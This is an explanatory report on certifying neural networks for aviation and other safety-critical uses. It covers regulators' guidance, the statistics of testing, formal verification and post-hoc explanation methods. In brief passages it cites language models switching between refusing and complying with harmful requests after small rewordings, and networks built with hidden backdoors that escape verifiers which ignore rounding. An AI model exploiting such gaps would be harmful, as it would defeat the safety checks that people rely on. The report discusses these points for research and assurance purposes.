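The data must match the operational design domain, the declared range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The car industry applies this term to the whole vehicle. According to Werner and colleagues, EASA calls the whole system's conditions the "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" only for a more detailed description of the conditions the network itself must handle.

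If the pneumonia network's developers had declared that it should work at any American hospital, they would have had to test it at hospitals outside the two systems that supplied its training images.

It remains unclear how to show that the data are sufficient. EASA expects applicants to quantify how well performance will carry over to new inputs. Luettig and colleagues applied EASA's guidance to their LED system and found no reliable method for showing that data represent the whole domain. They also found that the number of objectives hardly differed between level D and level A, which seems hard to reconcile with EASA's aim of matching the effort to the risk.

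EASA (2026) grades AI on four levels by how much authority people give it, separately from the letters for criticality. At level 0, the AI processes information without a link to a decision. At level 1, it assists a person. At level 2, it makes some decisions or takes some actions under human oversight. At level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A system that recommends cruising altitudes to a pilot would be at level 1, whatever its letter.

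EASA's explainability objectives also depend on the audience. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need technical information about the model's behaviour, while pilots need relevant information at the right moment and in suitable detail. Bezzecchi and colleagues list several ways to provide this information, including a more interpretable design, heat maps for image systems, and rules extracted from a network. Where nobody can fully explain the internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures, so opacity adds to an applicant's work but does not automatically rule out approval.

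These objectives are not yet binding rules. EASA has published them in concept papers, which it already applies to individual projects through special conditions. In November 2025 it took a step towards formal rules by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. In *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, EASA said that it would initially limit the criticality of AI systems and that safety-related systems could not continue learning in service.

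In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment. The draft extends the guidance to level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI. In the previous issue, EASA said that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods.

Some symbolic methods will also face new requirements. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the distinction that EASA draws. If programmers write every rule into the code, as with the bank's three loan rules, the result is ordinary software. If a reasoning engine draws its own conclusions from a store of knowledge, developers also have to show that the knowledge is correct and complete.

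### The FAA's approach and the unfinished standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has begun with individual projects instead of general guidance. It and the applicant agree on what evidence is acceptable for one system, and record the agreement in an "issue paper". In an early case, Collins deliberately chose a level D function, an altitude adviser that leaves the decision to the pilot. The company described the network, its operational design domain and its training, and supplied test results. The FAA then agreed to a way of showing that such evidence satisfies existing rules.

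The FAA has also supported a more general framework, the Overarching Properties. An applicant must argue that the specified behaviour is the right behaviour, that the system achieves it under foreseeable conditions, and that nothing else in the system has an unacceptable effect. When Luettig and colleagues applied the framework to the LED system, they found it more flexible than EASA's guidance, but they could not be sure they had covered every possible source of unintended behaviour.

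The two agencies are also helping to develop a joint standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE, a European standards body, calls ED-324 and its American partner, SAE International, calls ARP6983. The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on how developers build a network and doesn't cover the finished product enough. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

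The fifty image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained support the FAA's position on this point. Records of the training process would have looked equally good for all fifty, and only tests of each finished network could distinguish them. But those tests depend on developers having collected the right data.

The standard is still a draft. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The target date on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page is now 31 December 2026, with supporting information and use cases to follow in mid-2027. The first edition will cover only supervised networks that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and EASA will not initially accept networks at those levels.

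The draft thus stops at level C, and no authority is on record as having approved a network at that level. The best-documented success is the FAA's agreement with Collins on how to show compliance for a level D function. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean anticipated certification of its traffic detector by early 2025. But when EASA described its work on AI to other aviation authorities in September 2026, it named no approved system. Certification looks feasible for advisory functions whose failure would have limited consequences, but regulators and industry have yet to agree on what evidence would be enough for networks whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

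### Cars, medical devices and the AI Act

Carmakers have put networks into use with less evidence in advance. Luettig and colleagues note that carmakers rely on millions of hours of driving, and on human drivers to intervene when something goes wrong. Between June 2021 and May 2022, about 400 crashes in the United States involved cars with partly automated driver assistance. That number alone doesn't show whether the systems caused the crashes, or how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

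Medical AI depends more than airborne software on oversight by doctors and on explanations of individual results. The US Food and Drug Administration also lets manufacturers of medical AI define in advance what kinds of changes they may make, whereas any update to certified airborne software triggers recertification.

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, sets common requirements for high-risk AI in many industries. They cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and security. Users must be able to interpret a system's output well enough to use it properly, but the Act does not require that people be able to read a network's internal workings. In aviation, these requirements will take effect through EASA's rules, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to them.

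Outside aviation, the Act as adopted in 2024 applies the requirements from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which would include the bank's loan network. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer hold.

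### Whether an opaque part can be acceptable

An applicant might object that authorities approve whole systems, so nobody needs to understand a network if the rest of the system keeps people safe. Aircraft designers already combine redundant parts and monitors so that a single failure doesn't cause an accident. EASA accepts similar reasoning for AI tools that aviation companies use on the ground. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no qualification. A completely opaque AI system could therefore help write airborne software, provided the code passed all the usual checks.

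In flight, this argument works only if something other than the network can catch its mistakes. Ordinary software could reject a recommended altitude that the aircraft cannot reach, and the pilot could ignore an inefficient one. Pedestrian detection is harder to monitor, because a monitor that reliably detected every pedestrian the network missed would itself be a better detector than the network.

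A monitor can instead look for unfamiliar inputs. The LED system has a second network that compresses and then reconstructs each set of measurements. A large reconstruction error suggests that the device is not one of the known LEDs. But to show that this monitor works, the developers still have to anticipate what people might connect.

Adding a second copy of the main network helps only if the two are unlikely to fail together. With ordinary software, engineers reduce this risk by using different programming languages, compilers or processors. Luettig and colleagues say it's an open question how to make networks different enough, since their training data, design and starting weights may all matter. Two copies of the pneumonia network, for instance, would probably have shared its shortcut.

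For now, neither EASA nor the FAA lowers the required level of a network just because it is part of a larger system. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's June 2026 draft would allow one exception. EASA could lower the level by one for a system that demonstrably made flying safer overall, but never where a failure could be catastrophic.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is less willing to accept opaque parts. It told Halldale that black boxes are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. It also wants humans to remain the only decision-makers. Taken literally, the objection to black boxes would rule out even a level D altitude adviser whose recommendations the pilot can ignore.

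Pilots already depend on equipment they don't understand in detail, but its engineers understand it. After an accident, investigators can often trace a software fault to a particular line and requirement. EASA wants AI systems to record data for such investigations. With the recorded inputs, investigators could reproduce a network's error, but they would still have difficulty locating its cause and checking a repair.

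## What testing and mathematical proof can show about a network

Before a network enters use, a certifier has to judge how often it will fail in untested conditions. Testing can establish an upper limit on the failure rate if the tests resemble real use. A proof covers every input in a stated range, but only for properties expressed mathematically.

### How much testing a low failure rate takes

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need so many clean trials that a system with rate p would have less than a 5 per cent chance of matching the record:

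(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For a failure rate of one in 100, the full formula gives 299 trials and the approximation gives 300. If one trial fails, the testers need about 4.7/p trials in total.

Testing becomes impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours for a safety-critical function such as flight control. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

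Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected combining several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because testing could not show that the programs fail independently. Aviation relied instead on evidence about how engineers specify, write and check the code. As the difficulties with DO-178C show, much of that evidence is weaker for a network, so certification has to depend more on testing.

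Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*. There were then about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

All these figures hold only if the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use. Levy and Perl cite a study in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5 to 20 per cent of cases after small changes in wording or format. A thousand trials of one phrasing without a failure would therefore reveal little about how a model responds to other phrasings.

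### What 270 million driverless miles support

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has covered nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first two columns of figures below are Waymo's, and the last two are calculated from them.

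| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,025 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. Even the comparison for serious injuries is fairly secure, though it rests on about three crashes. With worse luck, a fleet that had three such crashes might have had eight or nine, but 58 would be very unlikely. The main uncertainty is whether the human benchmark is fair.

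Outside evidence points the same way. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), that was 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers, although Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than theirs. With only 64 crashes in total, the figure for any one city is uncertain, but an average can hide a city where the cars do worse.

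There is much less evidence about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over this distance. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers, and a record with one death would fall much further short.

The record also applies only to the kinds of road where it was collected. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the data come from urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance, and Waymo has used human crash rates on surface streets as its benchmark. Freeways have higher speeds and different hazards, so a fleet that moved onto them would need new evidence, even if its record on city streets were excellent.

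Software updates also weaken the record. The 3/p rule applies only to trials of one unchanging system, and Waymo has changed its software many times over those miles. Under a strict reading, the count restarts at zero with each version. A developer can argue that a small change leaves most of the old evidence intact, but that argument depends on further tests of what the update altered. The experiments with edited language models showed that a small change to a network's weights can have effects far from its target.

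Repairing a fault well makes the cars safer, but the repaired cars have not yet driven the miles that would show it. The record does support the conclusion that Waymo's past software had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on mapped city streets in five areas. That is stronger evidence than exists for most networks in safety-critical use, but Waymo obtained it only by putting the cars on public roads.

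### Estimating failures by sampling

Levy and Perl propose a way to estimate failure rates before a system enters use. A regulator first fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. They compare the choice of probability to setting a speed limit, which also accepts some accidents in return for mobility. The developer then estimates the actual probability with a tool called RoMA, which runs the network but doesn't need access to its weights. It works as follows:

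1. RoMA takes one input and makes many random copies of it, each altered by no more than the permitted amount.
2. It runs the network on every copy and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a mathematical transformation and checks again.
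4. From the fitted curve, it calculates the probability that a random alteration would push the score past the threshold for a failure.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians that the network classifies correctly. It averages the results and calculates a margin of error.

The method is fast because it assumes a normal distribution. Suppose that over 1,000 copies the highest wrong score averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that a failure requires a score of 0.5. None of the copies would come close to failing. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so under a normal distribution the chance of exceeding it is about one in a billion. Supporting the same figure by counting failures would take about 3 billion copies.

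That estimate depends entirely on the shape of the curve far beyond any score in the sample. If one alteration in 100,000 triggered a separate fault, a sample of 1,000 altered copies would miss it 99 times out of 100, and the true failure rate would be 10,000 times the estimate. The check in step 3 wouldn't help, because it covers only the scores that RoMA has collected. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so certify an unsafe system.

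On small networks for ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, RoMA's estimates of the failure probability differed from the exact values by less than 1 per cent. Another algorithm calculated the exact values by dividing the input range into ever smaller regions. It took hours, compared with under 16 minutes for RoMA, and did not finish within 24 hours on slightly larger networks. This is good evidence that RoMA is accurate for moderate failure rates, but it does not establish that RoMA is accurate for failures as rare as one in a billion.

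The normality assumption also fails for some systems. When researchers introduced random typing errors into text for language models, the scores often failed the normality check even after rescaling. RoMA's estimates were still close in an exhaustive comparison (94.44 per cent robust, against a true figure of 94.61), but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest either narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores pass the check, which means the certificate covers less, or counting every case, which is feasible only for small ranges.

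Their worked example is an automatic emergency braking system held to aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. They divide this limit among glare, lens damage and sensor noise according to how often a car would encounter each, but they report no measured failure rate for any real system. The margin of error would also be a serious obstacle, because they calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions about the data but is very conservative. Certifying an average failure probability of one in a billion this way, with 99 per cent confidence, would require about 2.3 × 10^18 sampled images, even if the estimated failure probability were zero for every image.

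For less extreme limits, the proposal has an advantage over road testing because a developer can repeat the whole procedure after each update. But it would not show how a car behaves at an unexpected road closure, because adding glare and sensor noise to ordinary images does not create images of one.

### The verification problem

Formal verification considers every input in a range instead of a sample. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the problem for a network f, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. The task is to decide whether this statement is true:

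For every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

The ACAS Xu networks receive five measurements, including the distance and direction to another aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and choose one of five pieces of advice. One property the system's engineers wrote is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Here P gives a range for each measurement, and Q rules out one piece of advice.

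A program called a verifier tries to settle the question. It may find a counterexample (an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q), prove that none exists, or run out of time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof covers infinitely many inputs and is harder to check.

### Bounds through a two-neuron network

A small network shows how verifiers work and why they struggle. It has one input, x, which lies between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

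- u1 = ReLU(x)
- u2 = ReLU(−x)
- output = u1 + u2

The network computes the absolute value of x, so its output never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier has to prove the weaker claim that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, u1 and u2 each lie between 0 and 1, and adding the two ranges gives an output between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. An output of 2 would require both units to be 1 at once, which is impossible because u1 reaches 1 only when x is 1 and u2 only when x is −1. The method bounds each unit separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same input. In a deep network, each layer starts from bounds that are already loose, and the error usually grows.

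Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error and proves the claim. If x is zero or more, u2 is zero and the output lies between 0 and 1. If x is zero or less, u1 is zero and the output lies in the same range.

In this example, the sign of x determines the state of both units. In general, the number of cases can double with every unit, so the 300 units of one ACAS Xu network would allow about 10^90 cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

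The Reluplex method split a unit into cases only when necessary. Checking the ACAS Xu properties still took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. A verifier can bound each unit with a straight line that the unit never rises above, instead of a fixed range. For x between −1 and 1, u1 is never more than (x + 1)/2, and u2 is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding the lines cancels x and gives 1, which proves the claim without splitting. The most successful verifiers now calculate such bounds on graphics processors. When the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits one unit into two cases, calculates new bounds for each, and discards any case it has proved, an approach called branch and bound.

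### The 2026 competition

The best measure of progress is an annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150, which discouraged guessing.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and gave no wrong answers, and PyRAT came third with 2,679. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

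The winner's results on six sets of problems show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
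| Image classifier for 200 types of object | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The overall success rate of 94 per cent applies only to these problems, not to networks in general. Almost a third of the problems came from the sentence classifiers, which have a single hidden layer of 128 units. The organisers also had to limit the total running time for each set of problems, and the people who proposed the problems chose networks with that limit in mind. The vision transformers, for example, have only two or three layers.

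The ACAS Xu results show that verifiers have improved considerably since Reluplex. Several settled all 186 problems within a time limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, including some that ordinary testing could easily have missed.

α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for VGG16, which has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. This is hard to reconcile with Levy and Perl's view that NP-completeness makes formal verification impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a large network can be easy to verify if most of its units can be shown to stay active, or stay inactive, for all permitted inputs.

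The VGG16 properties, however, were much narrower than those for ACAS Xu. Each allowed small changes to one photograph, affecting anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The 18 proofs therefore cover only slightly altered versions of 18 photographs, whereas an ACAS Xu property covers a whole range of encounters between aircraft, in terms that a pilot would recognise. The size of a network is a poor guide to the value of a proof unless we also know how large a range of inputs the proof covers and what that range means.

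### Why robustness is not correctness

The VGG16 proofs concern local robustness, the property that small changes to a given input leave the network's answer unchanged. For an input x and a limit ε, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write it as follows:

For every x′, if the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, then f(x) = f(x′).

They explain that research concentrates on this property because it is well defined even for images and text, where a full specification is often impractical. Bollig likewise points out that we can require that small changes to an image not switch the label from dog to cat without defining what a dog looks like.

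The definition compares the network's answers only with each other, so a network that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust. Competitions usually choose images that the network classifies correctly, so robustness there means that slightly altered copies are also classified correctly, but it still doesn't cover a dog in another pose or in different light. The pneumonia network could have been robust to small changes in every X-ray while relying on differences between hospitals, because altering each pixel slightly does not turn one hospital's X-ray into another's.

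Robustness can be the wrong thing to require. Under the bank's second rule, a repayment of 30 per cent of income is acceptable and one of 30.1 per cent is not. A network could pass a robustness test close to that limit only by breaking the rule.

Failing to be robust is still a serious fault in many uses, and a developer who checks only accuracy can miss it. The three traffic-sign networks correctly classified 82 to 96 per cent of the signs in their main test set. Yet α,β-CROWN found small pixel changes that altered the answer in 36 of the 45 problems, and it could not prove robustness in any of the other nine.

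Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks usually lose some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers trained this way on small colour photographs of ten types of object, with permitted pixel changes that a person would hardly notice. When each pixel value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 255, the best-verified network correctly classified about 83.5 per cent of the unaltered test images, and a verifier could prove that it stayed right under any such change for 66 per cent. When the permitted change rose to 8, the corresponding network's figures were about 57 per cent and 35 per cent.

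Verifiers can also prove properties that mean more to users. One of Bollig's examples is fairness, which requires that two loan applicants who differ only in characteristics such as gender receive the same decision. Another is equivalence, which requires two networks to give the same answer for every input in a region. If a developer updated a network and proved that the new version agrees with the old one throughout some region, the test results from that region would still apply. The competition's standard language for stating properties could describe only one network at a time until version 2.0, released in 2026, which can describe several.

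### How a proof can fail

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while networks run on computers that round the result of each operation. This rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

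Such differences are usually tiny, but a verifier looks for the worst input in a range, and that input may lie at the limit of what the property allows. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, whose algorithm finds inputs on which the running network violates a property that a verifier had proved. They also cite Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding. Verifiers also make the opposite error, reporting counterexamples that disappear when someone runs the actual network.

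Specifying the rounding exactly is difficult because it depends on the order in which the network adds its numbers, which may differ between processors or even between runs on the same graphics processor. A proof about the developer's copy may therefore not hold for the copy installed in an aircraft. Some developers avoid part of the problem by converting the network to whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order, but this requires different verification methods.

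VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of rounding. Earlier contests had accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated conditions, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges could count both as right. The organisers now run each counterexample on a fixed version of the software and require the input to satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result can't be used against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but doesn't settle which verdict is mathematically right.

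Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a set of problems in which the designers had hidden counterexamples to catch faulty verifiers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, compared with the winner's 123. But that set's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose false proofs.

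A sound proof about a network doesn't cover the software around it. Alberti and colleagues point out that programs commonly rescale the inputs before the network receives them, and that this step is often missing from both the network file and the property being proved. If a program rescaled the distance to an approaching aircraft incorrectly, the proof would still be valid, but the system could give dangerous advice. Engineers have to prove separately that the rescaling is correct and that the rest of the program uses the network's output properly.

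Verifiers can themselves be faulty, so some now produce a certificate for each proof, which a much simpler program can check. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a checker for the verifier Marabou that uses exact arithmetic, which makes checking slower. VNN-COMP's organisers hope eventually to require such certificates from every competitor.

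## Explanations produced after the fact, and whether they are true to the model

A verifier could prove that a loan network never treats two applicants differently because of their gender, but the proof would not explain why the network refused a particular applicant. Developers usually answer that question with a post-hoc explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) classifies most explanation methods as post-hoc. These methods leave the finished network unchanged, but their explanations may not match how it actually reached its decision.

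An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose a heat map for the pneumonia network highlighted a cloudy patch of lung. A radiologist would find that plausible, but it would be unfaithful if the network had relied on recognising the hospital instead. A map highlighting the metal token might be faithful even though it would look absurd. Asking radiologists whether a map looks right therefore measures only plausibility. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) identifies two common ways an explanation can be unfaithful: giving a reason that played no part in the decision, and leaving out one that did.

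### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model on every input would equal the model and make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the person relying on it can't tell whether their case is one of those.

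This argument is convincing for explanations that predict the model's output for every input, but a statement can be incomplete without being false. "It returns the larger of its two inputs" is a wrong description of the untidy maximum network, because the network fails on negative numbers. The guarantee that its output stays within 0.69 of the larger input over a stated range is true, though it leaves out most of the network's behaviour. But the explanation methods in common use rarely come with a statement of the inputs for which they hold.

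Rudin also points out that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal record, but not race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a second model that did use race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. Anyone who used the second model to explain the first would wrongly conclude that the first depended on race. In Rudin's view, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted such a model to COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin suggests calling these explanations "summaries of predictions" instead. That name would be accurate, but a defendant would still not know what the score was based on.

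### Saliency maps and LIME

A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a network's answer. In its simplest form, a program makes one as follows:

1. It takes one image and one label, such as "pneumonia".
2. For each pixel, it calculates how fast the network's score for that label would change if the pixel changed slightly. This rate is the gradient.
3. It draws the pixels with the largest gradients brightest.

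The same calculation works for any network with numerical inputs. For the untidy maximum network and the input (4, 9), the gradient is 0.997 for x2 and −0.005 for x1. These gradients faithfully describe the effect of small changes, because near this input the output follows x2 almost exactly. But if x1 rose from 4 to 20, the output would follow x1 instead, and a reader could not tell that from the two gradients.

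A map also shows only where the important pixels are, not how the network uses them. Rudin gives the example of a photograph whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, examines a wider region around the input:

1. It makes many altered copies of the input.
2. It runs the model on every copy.
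3. It fits a simple linear model to the results, usually giving more weight to copies close to the original.
4. It presents the weights of the linear model as the explanation.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any model. The user has to choose how much the altered copies may differ from the original input. With tiny alterations to (4, 9), LIME would give nearly the same result as the gradient. With alterations large enough to make x1 the larger number in many copies, it would give both inputs considerable weight. Both results would be correct for the region they cover, but the weights alone don't show which region that is.

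### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction for a baseline, which may be a single reference case or a group. SHAP starts from the baseline, switches the features to the person's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the prediction. It does this in every possible order and averages each feature's changes.

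Suppose a loan network uses two yes-or-no features and predicts these risks of default:

| Missed a payment | High repayment for income | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5% |
| No | Yes | 25% |
| Yes | No | 15% |
| Yes | Yes | 55% |

The features interact. A high repayment alone adds 20 points and a missed payment alone adds 10, but together they add 50.

An applicant has both problems. If the baseline is someone with neither, SHAP has 50 points to divide:

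- High repayment: switched first, it adds 20 points (5 to 25), and switched second, it adds 40 (15 to 55). The average is 30.
- Missed payment: switched first, it adds 10 points (5 to 15), and switched second, it adds 30 (25 to 55). The average is 20.

Now suppose the bank uses its existing borrowers as the baseline. None of them has missed a payment, but 80 per cent have high repayments, so their average risk is 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 5 = 21 per cent. If all of them had high repayments, the average would be 25 per cent. If all of them had missed a payment instead, it would be 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 15 = 47 per cent. The contribution of high repayments is therefore the average of 25 − 21 and 55 − 47, which is 6 points. The contribution of the missed payment is the average of 47 − 21 and 55 − 25, which is 28 points.

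| Baseline | Baseline risk | High repayment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with neither problem | 5% | +30 | +20 |
| Existing borrowers | 21% | +6 | +28 |

The two calculations give different main reasons for the high risk, although the network and the applicant are the same. Both are correct, because each compares the applicant with a different group of people. The result can mislead, however, if it is used to answer another question. A lower repayment would cut the predicted risk from 55 to 15 per cent, whereas a clean record would cut it only to 25. Yet an applicant who saw only the figures based on existing borrowers might conclude that a smaller loan would hardly help.

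### Early tests of these methods

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed that, as a minimum requirement for faithfulness, a map of a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew new maps after each step. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from a refinement called guided backpropagation hardly did, and still outlined the object in the photograph when the network could no longer recognise it. Such maps can look convincing just because they pick out edges.

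Passing the test shows only that a saliency map depends on the weights in some way. Méloux and colleagues warned in 2025 that newer interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of random networks.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues applied several explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and gradients, to the same predictions. They checked whether the methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners had no principled way of choosing between them. A bank could therefore choose the explanation that suits it, although, as the loan example shows, disagreement does not prove that any method is wrong.

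### What feature attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem has causes beyond a bad choice of baseline. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its feature scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline average. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature receives the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

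A model with one feature, income, shows why completeness causes trouble. The score for income must equal an applicant's predicted risk minus the baseline average. Two networks can agree on both numbers but differ near the applicant's income, where one predicts a lower risk for higher earners and the other a higher risk. Income gets the same score in both, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether earning more would lower the predicted risk.

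The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose a user looks at a feature's score and decides whether the model has some behaviour near a given input, such as a risk that falls as income rises. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of ruling it out when the model behaves in the contrasting way. Both refer to the worst case among all models the user considers possible. For any complete and linear method,

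specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The theorem assumes that the possible models include fairly simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent, and that some of the baseline lies outside the region of interest. The proof changes a model's behaviour only far from the applicant, which is enough to give the feature any desired score.

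Because the theorem concerns worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The networks were small, and the image tests treated single pixels as features, which few people would want explained. Still, the results suggest that the problem the theorem describes also occurs in practice.

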